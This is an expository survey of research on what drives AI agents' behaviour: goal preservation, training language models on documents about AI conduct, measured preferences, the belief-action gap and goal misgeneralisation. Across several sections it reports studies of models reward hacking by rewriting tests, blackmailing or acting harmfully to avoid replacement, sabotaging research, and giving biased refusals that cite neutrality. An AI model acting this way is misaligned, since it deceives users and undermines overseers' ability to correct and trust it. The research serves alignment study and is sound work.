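Omohundro's chess robot would resist any attempt to change its goal, and the same reasoning applies to changes that come from learning. A capable agent could foresee that a new idea might change what it wants. It could then keep a copy of its goals, check its later plans against them, or avoid the idea.

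An agent has this reason to protect its present goals only if it uses them to judge the future. Suppose a robot that wants paperclips can either keep its goal and make 90 of them, or rewrite itself to give every outcome a utility of 1,000, and make none. If it uses its present utility function, the options are worth 90 and 0, so it keeps its goal. A robot that judges each option by the utility function it would have afterwards values them at 90 and 1,000, so it rewrites itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls agents that choose in this second way hedonistic, because they want to judge their situation favourably at each later time.

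The agent also needs a present goal that applies to the choice. The agent that wanted location 3 in the short corridor can reject a change that would send it to the left end, since it never wanted to go there. But it can't use its old utility function to choose between new locations 3 and 4, because that function assigns a value to neither. It can adopt either translation and say it has kept its goal. Goal protection can therefore prevent a clear change of values, but it doesn't determine what an agent's values mean in a world the agent had not imagined.

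De Blanc suggests that designers could list many possible models in advance and translate the goal into all of them before they switch the agent on. The agent would then have a complete goal to protect, as long as the correct model was on the list. An agent could also protect a way of making decisions, like the people who value parliament, and accept whatever decisions that produces in new cases. How firmly a capable agent's goals stay in place thus depends on how its designers defined them as well as on how capable it is.

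### Language models that read about AI

These arguments are mostly about an agent that begins with definite goals. A language model, however, acquires its knowledge and its habits of behavior together. In pretraining, it learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, it learns to act as an assistant from examples and feedback. Researchers can change what a model reads and then test whether it behaves differently.

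*Social Priors* (2026) sorts the beliefs that researchers have implanted in models with artificial documents into those about the world, about the model's own situation, and about how AI systems behave. Documents about how AI systems behave are the most useful for this question, because a model that learns from them is also learning about itself.

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported an early experiment of this kind in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that violates the intent of a request, for example by rewriting a computer program's tests so that it always passes. The researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude. They trained some models on documents about a Claude that never reward hacks, and others on documents about a Claude that does so whenever it can. The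 documents discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it.

The XL model, one of the two most capable tested, reward hacked in 4.7 per cent of its answers before this training. Training on the documents about a hacking Claude raised the rate to 9.1 per cent, while training on the other documents lowered it to 3.5 per cent. For another model, Haiku, the first set raised the rate from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent and the second lowered it to 2.9 per cent. Not every model changed in the expected direction, and realistic post-training removed or greatly weakened most of the effects.

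These results suggest a change in what the models want but don't establish it, because the documents mixed two kinds of claim. Some were about Claude's aims, such as the claim that it wants to maximise its reward above all else. Others were about means, such as the claim that reward hacking is the most efficient way to get reward. A model that already sought reward might hack more only because it had learned that hacking is an effective way to get it.

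The documents about an honest Claude provide some evidence that beliefs about means had an effect. They included the claim that following the user's intent is the most efficient way to get reward. After training on them, the XL model reasoned about reward in 2.2 per cent of answers instead of 0.5 per cent, but it hacked less. Researchers could test this explanation by training one model only on the claims about aims and another only on those about means.

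Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, had more control over what their models read because they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They added documents about either well-behaved or misbehaving AI systems, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text. They asked the models to choose between two actions in thousands of imaginary situations. In one, an AI system designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current system's goals. The table shows how often, before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned action, the one that went against what developers would want.

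| Training text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect even in situations they did not cover, so the models had not just memorised the answers. Some of the effect survived post-training. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI also ended up choosing it less often than the model trained on ordinary text, so models do not simply adopt the behaviour their training text describes. The test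 used short questions with two answers, which is very different from giving a system real tasks and tools.

Tice and colleagues explain that before post-training, their questions measure how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. This prediction is a belief. After post-training, the model acts as the assistant, so its prediction of what an assistant would do helps produce its own behaviour. A person can read that people in her profession are usually dishonest and remain honest herself. In a language model, expecting a kind of behaviour and being disposed to it seem much less separate.

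This makes it hard to describe the change as one of belief alone or values alone. The documents gave the models information, but that information changed which outcomes they chose, including in new situations. The documents may also affect whether a model later protects its goals. Tice and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model that starts post-training with roughly the right values may be less likely to acquire a wrong goal and then pretend to have changed it.

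*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that documents can affect values. The researchers trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different explanations for the same taste in cheese. One set explained it by a preference for affordable things, and the other by a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on the same examples of this taste, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions on political questions.

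Since the examples were identical, the earlier documents must explain the difference. Each model acquired a preference that extended to things not in the examples, as one would expect of a value. Learning the cheese preferences also mattered, since models that only read the documents generalised less well.

The researchers found a similar pattern in a test where a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and can act harmfully to prevent this. Using documents that explained how an AI system should think about its own survival, followed by example conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this reduction. The documents gave reasons for good conduct as well as describing it, so the result can't show what description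 alone would do. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which added first-person reflections on values throughout pretraining and also found less misaligned behaviour, has the same limitation.

A model's idea of who it is also seems to affect how it behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research in a test when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude. The model had the same training in each case, so the name probably changed which character it took itself to be playing. The researchers reduced the rate of blackmail in another test from 65 to 19 per cent by training models on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AI. But the trained models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves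 think, so they had learned what Claude's values were without fully treating those values as their own.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a larger gap between what models say and how they learn. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes begin to misbehave in many unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They first trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, then taught them to hack. The models spoke favourably of reward hacking, as intended, but still became broadly misaligned. In the same setting, telling models that hacking was acceptable while they were learning to hack prevented the broad misalignment.

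The documents seem to have affected mainly what the models said about hacking. If they had given the models a firm belief that hacking was acceptable, one would expect that belief to affect what the models learned from hacking too. However, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic eliminated emergent misalignment with documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny found that documents work more predictably when they create a new association than when they have to override an old one. That may be why documents were so effective in the cheese experiment, where the models probably had no strong view about what a preference for cream cheese meant.

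## Whether language models act on their measured preferences and beliefs

A language model that speaks favourably of reward hacking may still learn from hacking as if it thought hacking was wrong. Other stated preferences could influence a model's behaviour just as little. Researchers can easily ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, but its answer helps predict its behaviour only if the same preference also affects what it does in other situations.

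### Choices between pairs of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked about each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

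They then looked for a utility function that fitted the choices. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with a variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and checked how well they predicted the rest.

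The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had cycles in less than 1 per cent.

The larger models also combined values with probabilities roughly as expected utility requires. For example, their utility for a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was close to the average of their utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by how likely the models thought each was to win. In another test, they valued situations according to what was likely to follow from them. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the models' beliefs about the world seem to have contributed to it.

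Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also had more similar utilities. The researchers think this is probably because the models learned from much of the same text, so the similarity may not show that learning in general leads agents towards the same values.

Choosing "A" or "B" has no consequences for a model, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the preferences extend beyond one-letter answers, but the models were still only stating what they would do.

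Forcing a choice may also make a model look more decided than it is. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models by having them compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and choose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflict. When the models could call two values equal or say that it depends, they did so in at least 48 per cent of the comparisons, and some did so every time. Rankings based on the remaining comparisons predicted forced choices in the dilemmas much better than rankings based on forced comparisons did. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

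### From preferences to advice and performance

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether preferences influence models that nobody has told to act on them. They asked five leading models to compare every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, then asked them in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should give to. The rankings from the two questions had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means that the orders are identical.

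This is weaker evidence than it seems, because asking which recipient a model prefers is so similar to asking which one it recommends. The models' refusals are better evidence. The models often declined to give advice about donations, and the researchers counted how many times they had to ask before they got an answer. All five models refused more often when they liked the recipients less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of them also cited the need to stay neutral in 27 to 30 per cent of refusals about the recipients they liked least, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of refusals about their favourites. A user who saw only one of these refusals could not detect the preference behind it.

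The effect on performance was much less clear. The researchers told the models that correct answers to yes-or-no questions about short passages would let a user donate prize money to a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relationship. The researchers found no effect on longer, agentic tasks.

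The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum because they wanted automatic responses. A model with more room to think might consider the recipient when deciding how hard to try. The effects may also have been weak because the models were already answering as well as they could, so no reward could have improved their answers.

### Offering a preferred outcome as a reward

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, addressed that second possibility by choosing tasks on which models can do better when asked. Seven models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese into English.

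The researchers first measured each model's preferences about policies and about saving the lives of different animals, nationalities and religious groups. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two texts without knowing which outcome each text would fund.

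Other comparisons tested whether anything in the prompt could change writing quality. The table excludes ties and shows averages across models and tasks.

| Comparison | Share won by the first text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong request for effort against no such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
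| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A preferred outcome did not reliably improve the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but asking for effort reliably improved it in 25. When asked for effort, the models wrote longer texts with rarer words and essays with more in-depth arguments. The models could therefore write better, and the judges could detect the improvement.

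The models wrote better when asked to make an effort, so they had not been doing their best. Arguably they had reason to do their best even for a low-ranked outcome, since saving the lives of a less favoured group is still worthwhile. They also wrote no better for a preferred outcome than when the prompt offered no outcome. An agent that wanted the outcome, and thought that better writing would help bring it about, should have made more effort.

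The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The effect was largest for grant abstracts, where the harmful version won only 30 per cent of comparisons. The expected consequences of a text can therefore influence how well a model writes it. However, the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, rather than the causes each model ranked lowest, so the worse writing may come from that training rather than from the measured preferences.

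### What the missing effect might mean

One objection is that the models may not have believed the competition was real. A model could want an outcome but see no point in working for a sponsor it thinks is imaginary, just as hungry rats run a maze badly when they don't expect food at the end. The best reply is that harmful outcomes in the same kind of competition did make the models write worse. The models also rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. But a model might avoid helping with a bioweapon even in a story, so its worse writing doesn't prove that it thought the sponsor was real.

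Another explanation is that developers train models to write well whatever the purpose, which may have removed the link between preference and effort. This would be a sensible aim, since users want a translator to work carefully even for clients it dislikes. Researchers could test the explanation by looking for the link in models that have not yet had this training. Even if the explanation is right, measured preferences don't drive effort in the assistants people use.

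The rewards may also have been too small, although the advantage of the preferred outcome did not grow with the difference in utility, and even an offer to save 1,000 lives had no visible effect. It would help to compare these results with how people behave in the same experiment. A woman who would much rather save elephants than cockroaches might not write a noticeably better essay for the elephants, especially if she doubted that anyone would pay. Without that comparison, the result shows that these preferences did not work as incentives, but not that language models differ from people in this respect.

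Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) provide the main counter-evidence in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models tended to rate explaining computer code high and counting to a billion low. In separate sessions, the models had to choose one of two tasks and carry it out. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher than the other on average. The ratings also correlated with the quality of the models' work at 0.33 to 0.41, about as strongly as in studies of people.

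These ratings compare different tasks, so they may partly reflect how well the model expects to do. A model that accurately predicts it will explain code well could rate that task highly and then do it well, even if its motivation had no effect on the result. The ratings correlated with the models' self-reported ability nearly as strongly as with how interesting and worthwhile they rated the task. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what success would achieve.

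Nahum and colleagues also kept the task the same and added a sentence to the prompt. A promise of $1,000 made a model more likely to choose a task. Encouraging sentences didn't consistently improve its work, but discouraging ones reliably made it worse. One discouraging sentence was that the task was probably too difficult and there was no point in trying hard, which is close to an instruction not to try. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Rewards can influence which task a model picks, and instructions about effort can influence how well it does the task, but neither study found that rewards reliably improve the work.

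### Inferring costs from diagnoses

These experiments measured preferences but not whether the models believed in the rewards, so a model that didn't respond to a reward may not have valued it or may not have believed in it. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs separately, using a version of the doctor's decision. They gave language models cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. A model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it saw the same evidence and stated the probability of illness.

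A doctor who can also defer the decision has a third loss to consider, which is the same whether or not the patient is ill. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 9 for a miss and 0.5 for deferring. The best choice is then to rule out illness when its probability p is below about 0.06, diagnose it when p is above 0.5, and defer in between.

The researchers looked for the costs that best explained each model's decisions given its stated probabilities, allowing for some randomness. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's stated probabilities, predicted the model's actual decision.

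| Model | Costs inferred from decisions | Costs the model stated for the task | Costs the model stated for a specific case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% | 28% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 41% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% | 60% |

The stated costs usually predicted the decisions much less well than the inferred costs did. Llama 4 Scout is an exception, mainly because its inferred costs also predicted poorly. The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, since the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they used to test them.

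A high match doesn't always mean that a model weighs one error against another. In some conditions, the models deferred almost every time, so a deferral cost near zero matches nearly all their decisions, but we learn little from it about how bad they consider a miss. The method also assumes that a model decides using roughly the probabilities it states. Small errors in these probabilities don't seem to matter much, since adding random errors of about 10 per cent changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5 per cent. It would be a more serious problem if a model used a completely different probability.

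### Changing the costs and changing the probabilities

Yamin and colleagues then tried to change values and beliefs separately. In some prompts they told a model which costs to use, and in others they gave it the true probability of illness. They measured how much the model's decisions improved under the costs they had specified, and compared this with the improvement they would expect from an ideal agent that always chose the action with the lowest expected cost.

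| Prompt | What changes for the ideal agent | Correlation with the actual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| States the costs | Its costs become the stated ones | 0.56 |
| States the costs | Its costs become those inferred from the model's new decisions | 0.91 |
| Gives true probabilities | Its beliefs become the true probabilities | −0.26 |
| Gives true probabilities | Its beliefs become the true probabilities, and its costs become those inferred from the model's new decisions | 0.75 |

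The correlation of 0.56 means that larger expected gains from correcting a model's costs usually went with larger actual gains. It was not higher because the models often failed to adopt the costs in the prompt: some moved only part of the way towards them, some went too far, and some moved in the wrong direction. GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction an eighth of the time with high reasoning and a quarter of the time with minimal reasoning. When the researchers used the costs that the models seemed to have adopted and left the beliefs unchanged, the correlation rose to 0.91. Stating the costs therefore worked mainly by changing the models' values.

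Giving the models the true probabilities changed more than their beliefs. If it had changed only their beliefs, the models would have improved most where those beliefs had done the most damage. The correlation was −0.26, a slight tendency in the opposite direction. It rose to 0.75 only when the researchers also let the penalties the models attached to deferring and to mistakes change. With a probability in the prompt, the models acted as if deferring had become worse relative to making a mistake.

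The researchers could calculate the two high correlations only after seeing the models' new decisions, so those correlations are not forecasts. The two lower correlations are closer to what someone could have predicted in advance. That person would have had some success predicting the effect of new costs, but none predicting where better probabilities would help most.

The apparent change in values is strange, because a probability is a fact about the patient and gives no reason to dislike deferring more. The change also happened when the researchers gave a model the probability it had stated itself, which was not new information. Suppose the doctor with costs of 1, 9 and 0.5 thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of illness. She defers, at a cost of 0.5, because diagnosing the illness would have an expected cost of 0.7. A colleague then writes "30 per cent" on her notes, and she makes the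 diagnosis. Perhaps she dislikes deferring no more than before, and seeing the number led her to do the calculation. But if we assume that she always follows the rule, we have to conclude that she now puts the cost of deferring above 0.7.

The models' decisions fit this explanation. When the prompt included the model's own probability, GPT-5 with high reasoning followed the rule in every case, up from 75 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 73 to 95 per cent. These figures use costs inferred separately from each set of decisions, so the models could have changed their values as well as become more consistent. But the probability gave them no new information, so it seems more likely to have prompted them to calculate than to have changed their values.

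### The belief-action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the step from beliefs and values to a decision. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, it saw the whole grid, reasoned in words and moved left, right, up or down.

The researchers estimated the model's beliefs with probes, programs trained to extract information from a model's internal activity. The probes predicted where the model was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers estimated its values with inverse reinforcement learning, which scored each situation based on the moves the model chose.

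They then calculated the regret of each move, which is how much value the agent can expect to lose compared with an agent that knows the true situation. Regret has two parts:

regret = belief-action gap + value of missing information.

The belief-action gap is how much an agent loses by not taking the best action given its own beliefs. The value of missing information is how much the agent would gain from having perfect information.

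The doctor from the start, who cannot defer, is an example. Suppose she counts a needless treatment as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9. At a 30 per cent chance of illness, her expected loss is 0.7 if she treats and 2.7 if she withholds treatment. Perfect information is worth 0.7 to her, and this is her whole regret if she treats. If she withholds treatment, her regret is 2.7. Of this, 0.7 still comes from missing information, and the remaining 2.0 is the belief-action gap, because her own beliefs and values supported treating.

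The researchers compared the moves the model made after reasoning with those it made when it had to move immediately. The table gives averages over 3,194 decisions.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of missing information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the gap between the model's moves and the best moves according to its estimated beliefs and values was about 43 per cent smaller. Its representation of its location did not seem to become clearer. In situations absent from their training data, the probes identified the model's exact location 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent afterwards.

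These figures depend on estimates of the agent's values that predicted its moves poorly. The estimates predicted only 29.2 per cent of moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, while random guessing among four moves would be right 25 per cent of the time. If the estimates are wrong, a move that looks inconsistent with them may be consistent with the agent's real values. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so part of the fall in the gap could come from the change in estimates. The agent may also still be tracking its location when a probe can no longer read it.

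Following individual decisions gives better evidence and doesn't require estimating the model's values. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. At some of these points, they also asked it six factual questions about its situation. They observed 682 changes of preferred move, and only 14 coincided with an answer going from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model gave up a best move for a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers were correct throughout. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall.

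Changing the text of the reasoning strongly affected which move the model preferred. When the researchers took the reasoning from one decision and placed it after the prompt for another, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made for that prompt. In another test, they added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the model's preferred move if it had given the move it would eventually have made a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, the sentence changed the preferred move 62.5 per cent of the time. A neutral sentence changed it in about 10 per cent of cases.

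The added sentence gave the model no new goal and no information about the walls, the key or the door, though one could say it gave the model a false belief about which move is best. If the model had worked out its move from its goal and what it knew about the walls, the key and the door, the sentence should have made little difference. Instead, the model seems to have acted largely on the last conclusion in its reasoning.

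### What carries over to new situations

If this step varies, an observer who ignores it will mistake some of its effects for values. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to avoid this mistake by estimating preferences and decision errors together. Three models played games with a scripted partner, where the models could contribute to a public good, pay to prevent a shared loss, or harvest a shared resource. The prompt explained the partner's strategy, so the models did not have to guess it.

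The researchers described a model's preferences by how much it cares about its own earnings, its partner's earnings, the inequality between them, and the environment. They also allowed for imperfect play, in which a model might look only one round ahead, give less weight to later rounds, repeat its last move, or choose inconsistently. A model that contributes little may therefore be selfish, or generous but unable to see how its contribution pays off later.

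The models valued their partner's earnings about as much as their own in 15 tests of the kind economists use to measure preferences, but gave those earnings almost no weight in the games. The difference persisted in the last round, when there were no future rounds to plan for, so short-sightedness can't fully explain it.

Behaviour in one game was a better guide to behaviour in another. The researchers instructed the models to have particular priorities, such as caring only about the environment. Predictions based on a model's behaviour in another game were generally at least as accurate as those that assumed it would pursue its instructed priorities perfectly. The instruction to care only about the environment led to an estimated weight on the environment of 0.99 (where 1 would mean that nothing else mattered) in the game about a shared loss, but only 0.42 in the game about a shared resource.

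Within each game, too, predictions of new choices were less accurate when the researchers estimated the preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning and choice than when they allowed for errors. This is direct evidence that how a model decides matters as well as its preferences. It doesn't show how much each contributes, because Abels and colleagues transferred the preferences and the errors between games together, and several combinations of the two can explain the same moves. The same identification problem arises with preferences and beliefs.

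Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, also found that a model's choices are a better guide to what drives its decisions than its own account of them. They gave models pairs of options that differed in four features. Two drugs, for instance, might differ in effectiveness, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. They used a model's choices in 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave each feature, and these weights predicted 80.4 per cent of its choices in new problems. But when they asked the model which feature had mattered most, only 61.0 per cent of its answers matched the feature that best explained the choice.

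Many of these disagreements were near ties, where two features mattered almost equally. The researchers examined some of the others by removing one feature from the description. Removing the feature that their weights identified changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, compared with 36.0 per cent for the feature that the model had named. The same pattern appeared when the options were policies or computer programs, but the researchers estimated new weights for each subject. Choices were therefore predictable from earlier choices of the same kind in each subject, but this does not show that a model has one set of priorities for everything.

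### A third factor

Bostrom's thesis and Hume's theory both concern what an agent knows and what it wants. These two things determine what an ideal agent does, because it always maximises expected utility. The language models in these experiments did not always follow that rule, and how closely they followed it changed with the prompt and how much they reasoned. How an agent turns its beliefs and values into action is therefore a third factor that can explain differences in behaviour. Suppose two doctors both put the chance of illness at 0.3 and consider missing the illness nine times as bad as treating needlessly. If one treats the patient and the other sends the patient home because she didn't think the case through, neither their knowledge nor their values explain the difference.

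No experiment has measured how large this factor is compared with the other two. It should shrink as agents become more capable, since an agent that often fails to act on what it knows and wants will not reliably reach its goals. Some results for larger models and for models that reason at length support this. When the prompt included GPT-5's own stated probability, the model followed the rule in 87 per cent of cases with minimal reasoning and in all cases with high reasoning. But the factor was large in at least some of the models tested. The rule failed to predict Llama 4 Scout's decisions in 39 per cent of cases, even when it used the model's own stated beliefs and the costs that best fitted its decisions.

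## What to look at when predicting an advanced AI system

If capable systems reliably act on what they know and want, then learning what they know and want is more useful for predicting them. But most methods for learning this involve studying a system's choices, and a forecaster may not have relevant choices to study if the system hasn't been built yet or is about to face a situation unlike any it has met. In those cases, the useful information could be about the system's goals, its knowledge or the options open to it.

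### Bostrom's routes to a forecast

Bostrom thinks people could predict some of what even a superintelligent system would do. If its designers can give it a stable goal, someone who knows who they are and what they intend can predict some of its behaviour before it exists. If engineers copy a mind from a particular human brain, the copy might keep that person's motives even after it becomes far more intelligent, although Bostrom warns that the copying or later changes could corrupt those motives. A forecaster who knows nothing about a system's final goals can still use instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue similar intermediate goals.

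The designers' intent and, for a system copied from a human brain, the original brain are both evidence about the system's goals, while predictions from instrumental convergence rely on its options. Today's developers can't fully rely on any of these. Post-training doesn't write a goal directly into a language model, and pretraining on human text passes on human goals much more loosely than copying a brain would.

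Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2023), asks the more basic question of what determines a mind's effects, meaning the ways the world differs from how it would have been without that mind. He is interested in the direction of these effects rather than their size, and in final effects rather than steps the mind may later undo. If an agent buys a factory on Monday and sells it on Friday, we learn little from the purchase about where the agent is heading.

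The whole mind and its surroundings determine its effects, but saying so is no more helpful than pointing at an entire computer when someone asks where it does addition. Running the mind and watching can't cover every case, since even a program that sorts lists has too many possible inputs for anyone to check them all. Benson-Tilsen therefore asks whether specifying some small part of a mind would determine its final effects, whatever the rest of the mind was like.

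In decision theory, a utility function seems to be the part that decides what an agent does. To do this in a real mind, it would have to stay in control while the mind rewrote itself and other parts pushed for other outcomes. Benson-Tilsen expects that a rule built directly into a mind would tend to be overridden by whatever organises the mind more deeply. The deciding part could also be a virtue the mind holds to rather than a stored goal, or a procedure like debate in a parliament. It could even be a belief, such as the assistance robot's fixed certainty that a person prefers paperclips to staples.

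Benson-Tilsen allows that some minds may have no single part that determines their decisions. In such a mind, whatever a forecaster identifies as the "goal" would be only one of many influences.

### Understanding a wish without sharing it

In a public debate about the risks of AI, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejected as a fallacy the idea of a machine that tries to fix climate change by eliminating people. She argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand why they wanted climate change fixed.

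Herd argues in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* that understanding what people want does not make a machine want it. A con man may understand his victim's wishes better than the victim's friends do, and use that understanding to rob him. If a system correctly answers difficult questions about human values, a forecaster can rule out some misunderstandings, but can't conclude that the system will act on those values.

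Herd thinks Mitchell is still partly right, because designers can use what a system understands to set its goals. Early writers on AI risk feared that a learning machine might suddenly become too capable to control, so they assumed people would have to specify its goals before it learned anything. But neural networks have improved fairly predictably during training, so developers can pause training and choose a goal from among the concepts the system has already learned.

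A limited number of human ratings can shape a language model's answers to a huge range of questions because the model already has concepts that fit what the raters liked. Developers can also state an agent's goals in ordinary words. A more speculative plan, by the researcher Steve Byrnes, is to get a system to think about a concept such as human flourishing, find out which parts of its network are active, and make its decision-making process assign the highest value to those parts.

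If designers set goals in this way, a forecaster needs to know what the system's concepts cover. Two systems that both have the goal of human flourishing could produce very different worlds if only one system's concept of flourishing includes people kept content by drugs. Herd expects goals set this way to match human values only loosely at first, and leaves open whether the match would survive further learning or new circumstances.

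### When skill survives and the goal does not

The designers' intent is a poor guide to what an agent will do if training produces a different goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays skilful in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this.

In one experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

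A forecaster might think the agent is equally likely to have learned to seek coins or to run right. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in the training levels, so knowing which one the agent has wouldn't improve the forecaster's predictions there. In a level where the coin is somewhere else, knowing the goal would raise the forecaster's accuracy from 50% to nearly 100%.

One agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It seemed to value keys for their own sake, even though they had only been a means to a reward.

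These agents might instead have had the right goal and a false belief. Every key was useful in training, so an agent that cared only about chests but still believed keys were scarce would also collect them all. Langosco and colleagues themselves suggest that an agent might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the next maze, but their later predictions differ, because finding that keys are useless should correct a false belief about them but need not change a liking for them.

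The reward in these experiments was the one the designers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with cases where the goal people give a system is itself a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment it describes, feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A forecaster therefore has to ask both what developers rewarded and what else happened to correlate with it.

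More knowledge can make the results of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. Improving the model of the world should reduce blunders, but if the model of reward is wrong, the same improvement makes the agent better at achieving the wrong thing.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a theorem by Richens and Everitt that any agent that is robustly capable in an environment must have learned what causes what there. A forecaster who also understands that environment can therefore assume that the agent's beliefs about it are roughly true, which leaves the agent's goals as the main unknown. This reasoning fails when the agent understands the environment better than the forecaster does. The forecaster would then also gain from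 seeing the agent's model of the world, because it shows which actions the agent would think best.

Later research has tried to predict and prevent goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it in the test levels. Ordinary training optimises average reward, so such cases can have little influence on it. If the coin is away from the end in one level in a thousand, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1 per cent of the available reward.

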